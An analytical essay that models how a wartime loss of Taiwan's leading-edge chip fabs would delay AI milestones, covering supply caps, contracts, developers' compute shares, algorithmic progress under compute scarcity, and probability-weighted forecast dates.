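TSMC's expansion shows how slowly capacity responds to demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. In March 2026 they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years, because it first had to build space for the machines. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2028 and one in Japan during that year.

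Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was more optimistic in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand. Patel replied that other guests had told him the opposite (*Jensen Huang*). Huang had an interest in reassuring customers, and he was describing an industry that still had TSMC's engineers and fabs. Two years is therefore a low estimate of how long a cap would bind after a war.

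Suppose the cap does bind for two years, a fifth of leading-edge wafer production survives, and AI chips used half of the wafers before the loss. During those two years, AI chip production stays at 20% of today's rate if buyers keep their old shares, or 40% if AI chips get all the surviving wafers. After that, production either goes back to doubling every year or, if high prices have paid for enough new fabs, quadruples every year until it returns to the baseline.

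| Response to high prices | Delay to 200 units | Delay to 3,200 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| AI outbids other buyers | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| New capacity after two years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Both | 1.8 years | 8 months |

Outbidding cuts about a year from either delay. New capacity shortens the delay to the main milestone by more than three years, but the delay to the nearer one by only about eight months. A forecaster who expects the milestone within a year or two should therefore focus on who would get the surviving wafers. For a milestone five years away, how fab construction responds to high prices matters more, and quadrupling every year is an optimistic assumption about that response.

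### Contracts, allocation and export bans

All of this assumes that the highest bidder gets the chips. Contracts would prevent that at first. Tom's Hardware reports that at the end of October 2026 Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, of which $203 billion falls in its next fiscal year. A promise to buy wafers from a destroyed fab would be worthless to Nvidia, and the surviving fabs have contracts with other customers. Samsung, for instance, has orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, though it has also begun to supply Nvidia's data-centre business.

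AI could therefore get less than its old share of the surviving wafers. In the wafer example, that share would be 5 of the 20 that survive. But AI chips come almost entirely from TSMC, so AI customers might hold contracts for only 2 of the 20. If every contract held, AI would lose 92% of its supply until other customers' contracts expired or those customers agreed to sell.

Contracts also delay the rise in prices. Nvidia is honouring old orders at the agreed prices even though its own costs have gone up, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% this quarter. Its new prices take effect in the next fiscal year. In a price model with quarterly steps, the day of the shock would therefore be too early to raise the price. However, long contracts can speed up construction. TSMC spent $10 billion on 20 nm capacity in 2013 on the promise that Apple would fill it (Kundojjala,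 Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Apple-TSMC*), and Nvidia has indicated that it could prepay suppliers to expand.

Governments could override both bids and contracts, as participants in Martin and colleagues' crisis exercise wanted. If a government reserved half of the 20 wafers for other users, AI companies would get at most 10, a 60% loss, whatever they offered to pay. A government that saw AI as vital to the war could instead assign them all 20 at the old price. The forecaster would then have to predict a political decision, and AI companies' budgets would be little help in predicting it.

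An export ban works like a separate cap for each country. Nvidia's current forecast includes no sales of data-centre chips to China because of American restrictions, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. A Chinese developer therefore can't legally get more of those chips by paying more. After a war, a ban could also reduce the world's supply, because an AI chip needs parts from several countries. If South Korea kept its high-bandwidth memory at home, processors from the Arizona fab would remain unfinished, however much American buyers offered for the memory.

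## The largest training run and the world's compute stock

The losses so far have applied to the world's compute as a whole. Many milestones, however, depend on what one company can train with its own chips, and in a shortage that company's share can grow while the total stands still. Four factors determine the size of the largest training run:

largest run = compute stock × one developer's share × part of its chips used for the run × duration

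Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, and a developer with 10% of them uses a fifth of its share for a three-month run. The run uses the equivalent of half a unit for a year (100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25). If the world's stock were half as large, the developer could still do the same run by taking six months or by getting 20% of the world's compute.

Training runs would probably get longer after a fab loss. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) assumes that runs take two to nine months, and that they take longer if hardware and software stop improving. A developer who expects much better chips next year has a reason to finish soon and start again. Without that reason, a run might take nine months instead of three and use three times the compute. In the running example, this would make up for 1.6 years of lost growth, but the model would be finished six months later.

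### Going from 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips

Suppose a developer holds 10% of a world stock of 100 units. In the baseline, the stock doubles each year, so the developer's 10 units become 20 after one year and 40 after two. If the stock stays flat instead, the developer can still have 40 units after two years by doubling its share twice, to 40%, which offsets the two lost years of growth.

This works only once. In the third year the baseline would give the developer 80 units, but it still has 40. Another fourfold rise would require 160% of the world's chips, so from then on the developer falls a year further behind for every year that the stock stays flat. In general, a rise in share makes up for this many years of lost growth:

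log(new share / old share) / log(g)

The table applies the same rise to some of the production losses from earlier sections. The developer's target is 320 units, 32 times what it has today. It reaches that target when the world has 3,200 units, the main milestone, if it holds 10% of the world's stock, or 800 units if it holds 40%.

| Loss | Delay if the share stays at 10% | Delay if the share rises to 40% |
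|---|---|---|
| Lasting production cut of 80% | 2.3 years | 2 months |
| Lasting production cut of 90% | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Lasting production cut of 95% | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Three-year freeze | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| Three-year halt, restart at the old level | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |

For a target of 20 units, the developer needs only a fifth of the chips already installed. Two developers of equal size could reach it by merging, without any new chips. A shock that made companies or governments pool their chips could therefore make a near milestone arrive sooner.

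The baseline may already include a rising share, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Against a baseline of fourfold growth, a rise in share from 10% to 40% makes up for one lost year instead of two. A forecaster who extrapolates the leading company's recent growth and also adds pooling after a war counts part of the rise in share twice.

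The headroom is also shrinking. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If a single developer's share rose from 10% at the same pace, it would be 18% after two years, and raising it to 40% at that point would add 1.2 doublings. A fab loss in 2030 might therefore reduce the largest run almost in proportion, while the same loss today would not necessarily do so.

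### How AI chips are divided among companies

The range from 10% to 40% comes from the second *International AI Safety Report*, which cites a study that puts a single company's share of the world's data-centre AI chips somewhere in that range. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this estimate to argue that major companies can keep growing for a while by capturing more of the stock. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has the same sentence.

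The estimate goes back to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, where it is much more tentative. The share one lab owned "might be somewhere between 10% and 40%". The only figure given with this range is that Meta reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023. That figure is weak evidence about ownership of the whole stock because it covers one year's purchases of one chip model and leaves out the chips Google designs for itself.

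Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides better data, estimating how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference estimate of the compute in operation at that time.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the world's operating compute |
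|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

The shares depend on the delay between a chip's production and its installation. If the delay is two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were operating, and the five developers had about half. Either way, 10% to 15% is a good estimate of the leader's share, and 40% is roughly what one project would have if all five merged, so the worked example assumes a very large consolidation. On these estimates, the merged project would have 3.5 times what OpenAI had, compared with the factor of 2.5 in the simulated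 invasion of Taiwan.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. But Google divides its chips among DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers, with about half going to the cloud business. A forecaster who assumed that Google's largest training run used the full 25% would overestimate the run's compute by more than a factor of two, even before subtracting the chips used to run experiments and serve users.

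### Training runs, experiments and users

The final training runs of released models account for a small part of a company's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research compute spending with the estimated cost of these runs. The runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

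OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference (running models for users). If the final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute over the year, or roughly half a percent of the world's. The largest run is therefore far below any physical limit set by the number of existing chips.

A company that loses compute can protect its final run for the same reason. Suppose it planned to use 100 units of compute in a year: 50 for inference, 45 for experiments and other research, and 5 for the final run. A shortage leaves it with 20 units. If it cuts inference to 10 units and keeps the final run at 5, it has 5 left for experiments and other research, 89% less than planned. The sixfold slowdown described earlier was instead calculated by applying a tenfold cut equally to all research uses.

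The size of the largest run is a poor measure of progress on its own. GPT-5's final run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can spend less on experiments because they learn from the leaders. If so, a follower could put a larger share of its reduced budget into its final run. MiniMax's higher share for the final run fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

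### Limits on concentrating chips

The chips a company controls are rarely in one place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 40% of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and these are hard to combine in a single run because they need different software.

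Building one huge new machine would be difficult after a fab loss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer will need about 2 million chips in 2030 if its chip count keeps growing by 1.6× a year. That is 1% to 27% of the 7.4 to 144 million AI chips that the paper expects factories to make that year. If a war cut production by 90%, the share would rise to between 14% and 270%. At the top of that range, the builder would need almost three years of the world's reduced output or would have to take chips from existing data centres.

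The alternative is to train across several sites, which Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. During training, the sites have to exchange updates to the model after each batch of data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis calculated what this costs if fibre 11,000 km long connects the sites:

- Light needs 55 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, and each update takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. This allows at most 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens (pieces of text) per batch, the limit is a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.
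- Bandwidth is the tighter limit. A single switch of the best kind then available would need about 5 seconds to send the updates of a model with 16 trillion parameters, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP.
- With more switches and the better equipment that Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Even the limit with one switch is more than a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, so distance alone would not prevent pooling. Somebody would still have to lay the fibre and get the sites to work together.

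Contracts slow the movement of chips between companies but don't prevent it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so a company can substantially increase its share of compute without a merger. When a cloud company runs Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for its own customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Such chips make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute.

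A company can gain only a limited amount of research compute by taking chips away from users, and it would lose revenue by doing so. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped serving everyone, its research compute would grow by half at most, which equals seven months of growth in the running example. A company that splits its compute evenly between users and research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would double its research compute.

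The same customers brought in $16.3 billion, almost $7 for each dollar spent on serving them. That revenue helps to pay for the research, and most of the bills are fixed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade and would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity. A developer could therefore stop using its data centres to serve customers for a few months before a decisive training run, but could hardly do so for years unless a government paid. A chip shortage would ease this constraint somewhat, because Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve and could raise prices to earn the same revenue with fewer chips.

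### The first capable system and its wider use

The quantity a forecaster should track depends on the milestone. Building the first system with a given capability takes one sufficiently large training run and the experiments that lead up to it, and a single company can do both. Wide economic effects require enough chips to run the system for millions of users, so they depend on the world's compute stock, whoever owns it.

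After an 80% production cut in the running example, a developer whose share rises to 40% reaches 320 units about two months late. If 320 units are enough to train the first capable system, the cut hardly delays it. But at that point the world has 800 units instead of the 3,200 in the baseline, so it can run only a quarter as many copies of the system. The world's stock reaches 3,200 units 2.3 years late. Two forecasters could therefore put the delay from the same war at two months and at more than two years, and both could be right, because one is measuring the largest training run and the other the world's compute stock.

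Chips that a developer no longer needs for research could serve users instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that uses 50% of its compute for research on new capabilities, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Once it finishes developing its most capable system, the customers' share can rise to 95%. This roughly doubles the compute for running the system, but like pooling, it can happen only once. Gan also considers the case in which the freed chips cannot serve customers. Anthropic describes its compute in a filing as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns there that leased hardware might suit its needs poorly if those needs change.

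Milestones that depend on research lie between the two cases. One is the Automated Coder, which a company can reach only after running many experiments. In its 2025 compute forecast, the AI Futures Project expected a leading company in 2027 to use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5–10% for running the AI systems that do the research. Pooling compute helps with such a milestone less than it helps with a single run. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so four times the compute doubles the pace. The AI Futures Model developer's rule of thumb for experiment compute implies that the same increase multiplies the pace by 1.7. Merged companies might do somewhat better, because they would stop repeating each other's secret experiments.

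Existing models treat the developer's share differently. In *GATE*, all training compute goes into one run, so a fab loss reduces that run, which can't make up for the loss by taking a larger share. A forecaster using the AI Futures Model has to decide how much of a world loss reaches the leading company, because applying an 80% cut in world production directly to the model's compute series assumes that the company's share stays the same.

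## Whether algorithmic progress softens or deepens the loss

Most of the delays given so far are delays in reaching a level of physical compute, with algorithms held fixed. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips. If they continued at the same pace after the fabs were lost, the loss would delay AI capabilities by less than the earlier tables show. If they need a growing supply of chips for their experiments, the loss would slow algorithmic progress too.

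### Algorithms that improve at their own rate

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast and Cotra's report both treat algorithmic efficiency as a trend in calendar time. Suppose the compute in the largest training run multiplies by g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a. Effective compute then multiplies by g × a, and a level drop by a factor k delays every milestone by this many years:

log(k) / (log(g) + log(a))

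Algorithmic progress adds a second term to the denominator of the earlier conversion formula. Suppose algorithmic efficiency in the running example also doubles every year. Effective compute then quadruples annually, with algorithms supplying half of the progress. The nearer milestone becomes 4 times today's effective compute and the main milestone 1,024 times, so the baseline still reaches them after one year and five years. If hardware stops growing, effective compute doubles once a year instead of twice. If hardware instead suffers an 80% level drop but keeps its baseline growth rate, either milestone is delayed by 1.2 years, compared with 2.3 years without algorithmic progress.

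The assumption that algorithms supply half of progress is only a convenient one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5× a year for small training runs to 10× a year for all stages of development. If compute doubles annually, algorithms supply 37% of progress at the low end and 77% at the high end. Software also supplies most of the progress towards AGI in most simulations of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes most of the recent gains in predicting text to larger compute budgets.

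A large share for algorithms softens a fab loss only if they would keep improving without more chips.

### From compute growth to capability growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They reach their main result in five steps:

1. An AI system's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective training compute, A × C. Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency.
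2. The growth rate of Y is therefore γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.
3. Algorithms follow the research law, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experiment compute. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If developers always split research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. The growth rate of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute.
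5. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. If the growth rate of compute halved, they would double every 14 months.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption about experiment compute is contestable, as the three researchers acknowledge. It rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research without more chips. The historical trend can't settle whether the assumption is right, because AI companies' research staff and compute grew over the same years, and either could have driven algorithmic progress.

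### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share their algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every model family. The three researchers checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two openly available families with models of several sizes. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

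A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. After adjusting for this, the slope explained 95%. γ is estimated at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

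The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and a curve in which γ declines as compute grows fits slightly better. A more basic limit for modeling a fab loss is that the test gives no evidence that algorithms need more compute to improve. It supports the link between effective compute and time horizon, which a forecaster who expects algorithms to improve without more compute can also accept.

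### The forecasts, and time horizons since

The forecast mentioned earlier, which delays one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, combines this formula with OpenAI's projected spending. It assumes that the compute each dollar buys keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. A forecaster would have to lower that rate to account for the loss of the leading-edge process. An accompanying web app converts any compute path, entered in dollars or FLOP, into a path for time horizons. FLOP is the better choice for a fab loss because the dollar option applies the old price-performance trend.

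Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote in September, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that the best AI systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, as in the old trend, and reached one month in 2029, it would be roughly 3 to 11 working hours in September 2026. Progress therefore seems to have been at least as fast as the old trend, although the tasks and measures differ. Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

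None of this tests the forecast for 2033, because OpenAI's projected slowdown begins only around 2028. But if time horizon growth has sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, that would count against strict proportionality.

### Gradual slowdowns and sudden cuts

The formula uses the long-run rate of algorithmic progress. While compute grows as quickly as it does now, the actual rate gets halfway to a new long-run rate within months, so the approximation works well for a gradual slowdown. If compute stops growing, the long-run rate is zero, so under the formula algorithmic progress stops the same day.

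In the research law itself, progress continues, because researchers can still run new experiments on the old chips. It slows only because each improvement is harder to find than the last. If algorithms were improving at rate r before the halt, their growth rate t years later is

r / (1 + β × r × t)

In the running example, r is 0.69. If β is 0.8, as Davidson's estimates imply, the growth rate takes 1.8 years to halve.

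The formula is even less suitable for a sudden loss of installed chips. It would lower A along with C, as if most past discoveries had been lost, and shorten the time horizons of existing models.

The table compares the delays under three assumptions about algorithms. The middle column uses the research law with β and λ both set to 0.8, and experiment compute rises and falls with the stock.

| Loss and milestone | Algorithms double every year regardless | Algorithms follow the research law | Algorithms grow only as fast as compute |
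|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting production cut of 80%, nearer milestone | 6 months | 10 months | 1.6 years |
| Lasting production cut of 80%, main milestone | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Three-year halt, restart at the old level, nearer milestone | 1.0 year | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Three-year halt, restart at the old level, main milestone | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Permanent halt, nearer milestone | 1.0 year | 2.7 years | never arrives |
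| Permanent halt, main milestone | 5.0 years | over 400 years | never arrives |

Strict proportionality approximates the research law well for the main milestone, as long as compute eventually grows again. But it overstates the delay to the nearer milestone. After an 80% production cut, that delay is 10 months under the research law and 1.6 years under proportionality.

When algorithmic progress depends on experiments, it does little to soften the loss. The 80% production cut delays the main milestone by 2.3 years with fixed algorithms and by 2.1 years under the research law. The AI Futures Model lies between the extremes because research labour also contributes to progress in that model. In the growth-stop run described earlier, AI advanced at about a quarter of its former pace.

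### When labour can replace experiments

An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds human researchers to the law, with about two-thirds of the weight on labour and one-third on experiment compute. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small mainly because OpenAI's staff grows by only 1.6× a year in the calculation.

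AI could make research labour grow much faster than 1.6× a year. If compute stopped growing, the appendix's formula implies that algorithms would improve by about 1.35× a year with staff growth of 1.6×, but by 4.3× a year if research labour grew tenfold annually. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

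How much the extra labour would help depends on whether it can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When it is close to 0, the scarcer input sets the pace. For compute K and labour L with equal weights, research effort is

(½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table sets both inputs to 1 before the loss and shows research effort afterwards.

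| Elasticity of substitution | 80% less compute | 80% less compute and ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% of the old effort | 370% |
| 1 | 45% | 140% |
| Close to 0 | 20% | 20% |

The first and last rows both use estimates from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The study estimated σ at 2.58 when it treated all research compute alike. When it assumed instead that experiments have to grow along with the leading models, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

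The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, and because companies rarely disclose their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption is a particular problem for the version with larger experiments, where the ratio of research compute to training compute is the main input.

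If a fab loss cuts research and training compute by 80% each, their ratio stays the same. A developer's largest model is then smaller, but the developer can run as many experiments near that model's size as before. By that formula, algorithms would keep improving at the old pace, even though σ is near zero. The last row of the table therefore applies only if experiments have to stay at their old size, for instance because researchers have already learned what they can from smaller ones.

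Evidence from 2026 on how far compute limits AI research is mixed, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger models, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might get better at it.

AI systems that do research also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. After a fab loss, this use would compete with experiments for chips, unless AI systems needed less compute to run or the developer diverted chips from serving customers.

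More AI labour doesn't always produce more progress, either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The test covered a single task, and the agents' results came from one run, but it suggests that current agents run out of good ideas while they still have compute to use.

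If AI labour became a good enough substitute, its improvements alone could speed up AI research, and a fab loss after that point would slow algorithmic progress much less. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by 15%. They put the increase since early 2025 at roughly 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that probably overstates the benefit. They think the effect is getting stronger, so a forecaster who expects a war in several years should give this possibility more weight than one who expects it next month.

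### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the features together was only 7.9.

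They then trained models of different sizes and found that one change, the switch from LSTMs (an older type of neural network) to Transformers (the design behind today's language models), became more valuable with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

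The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. The reconstruction explains a 3,360-fold gain, not the full 22,000-fold, and leaves out reasoning models and recent work on reinforcement learning, which could depend on scale differently.

The 88% isn't the share of algorithmic progress that would stop with the fabs. At 2017 compute levels, the switch to Transformers already gave a gain of about 77 times. If compute had been frozen that year, developers would have kept that gain and lost only the further growth that came with larger runs. But they might not have recognised a design whose advantages appear only at a larger scale, because they couldn't have tested it at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute, including those from the chip supply chain, to slow the discovery of better algorithms as well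 as their use.

Past trends may also overstate how fast algorithms improve without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern Transformers that all use the same algorithms. The models appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but show no yearly gain when compared with simpler Transformers. A forecaster who continued the 63% trend after compute stopped growing would count gains that come only from larger training runs.

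In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is not A × T but

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A catches up with T, and after that capability stays at T² until more chips arrive. In the running example, if A and T are equal today, a halt in compute growth would stop progress immediately, however many algorithms researchers discovered.

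The research behind new algorithms has also used more and more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that the hardware capacity used to develop them grew 2.14× a year (95% confidence interval 1.44× to 2.76×). Growth this fast can't be due only to cheaper compute. But researchers may have used more chips because they had them, so the trend doesn't show how many they needed.

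### Efficiency work under scarcity

Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to grow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a long shortage would give researchers more reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Eli Lifland writes in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that once AI gives a project vast amounts of labour, the project can choose research that needs fewer experiments. The model doesn't include this shift, so it may overstate how much a compute shortage slows research.

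Some evidence suggests that progress at a fixed, modest scale can be fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They cite a slower rate for small-scale progress, roughly 1.5-fold a year, from Gundlach and colleagues, though GPT-2 was much larger than the models in those experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that improvements which don't depend on large amounts of compute can together be worth up to 3.5 times as much compute. One example is FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. But developers already use these methods, so a forecaster can't count the 3.5-fold gain again after a future shock.

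American export controls have left Chinese developers short of leading chips, which makes them the closest thing to a real test of whether better algorithms can make up for lost chip supply. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, one of the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China. It saved compute with 8-bit arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. V3 was competitive with leading American models when it came out in December 2024, so a developer with fewer and weaker chips can stay close to the frontier.

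It is harder to tell whether scarcity caused the improvements. Researchers at Google had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, without a comparable shortage, and Gundlach and colleagues put the design's benefit at only about twofold. DeepSeek had a strong reason to refine the method and did so, but nobody knows what it would have achieved with more chips. Chinese companies could also learn from foreign research and models developed with far more compute, an advantage that would shrink if every developer faced the shortage.

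Scarce compute hasn't made experiments unnecessary either, since final training runs took only a minority of research spending at the two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls may slow AI progress, because the most valuable improvements still depend on compute, but can't fully prevent it.

A cautious forecaster could treat the redirected effort as a one-off twofold or threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the running example, that would make up for 1.0 to 1.6 years of lost growth in compute. The Chinese record doesn't justify assuming that algorithms would improve faster than before throughout the shortage.

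## From a conditional delay to a forecast date

The delays so far apply only if the world loses the fabs, and nearly all of them assume that this happens today. A forecaster who wants a single date for transformative AI also needs the chance that the loss comes before the milestone, and the delay it would cause in each year in which it might come. The expected delay is

p₁ × D₁ + p₂ × D₂ + … + pₙ × Dₙ

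where pᵢ is the chance that the shock happens in year i, Dᵢ is the delay it would then cause, and n is the year in which the baseline reaches the milestone. The sum stops there because a later shock can't delay a milestone that has already arrived.

If the yearly risk is a constant q, the chance of a shock within n years is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At 3% a year, that gives 14% over five years and 26% over ten. A shock is therefore less likely to come before a nearer milestone. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about four years away, and at 3% a year the chance of a shock in that time was 11%. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, his median was 15 months away, which lowered the chance to under 4% even with the same yearly risk to Taiwan.

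### A two-year and a six-year delay

Suppose that without a shock the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The yearly risk of a shock is 3%, and any shock before the milestone delays it by a fixed number of years. Table entries are in years from now.

| Delay caused by a shock | Mean arrival | Median arrival | 90% chance of arrival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
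| 2 years | 5.3 | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| 6 years | 5.8 | 5.4 | 11.1 |

Tripling the delay triples its effect on the mean, from 3.3 months to 9.9, but raises its effect on the median only from 2.9 months to 5.1. Longer delays would not move the median further, because all the delayed arrivals already fall after it. With a delay of 60 years, the median would still be 5.4 years, while the mean would exceed 13 years. If some shocks prevented the milestone permanently, the mean would not be finite.

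If a forecaster were certain that the baseline reaches the milestone in exactly five years, neither delay would change the median, because 86% of the outcomes would stay at five years. Most AI forecasters publish medians, which barely change when a forecast includes an unlikely but very damaging event. The 90% column shows the effect of such an event much better.

### How the delay depends on the date of the shock

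A fixed delay is a simplification. In the running example, suppose the stock and production keep doubling until the shock, which comes some time before the baseline reaches the main milestone.

| Loss | 5 years before | 3 years before | 1 year before | 3 months before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cut of 80% of installed chips | 13 days | 7 weeks | 6 months | 9 months |
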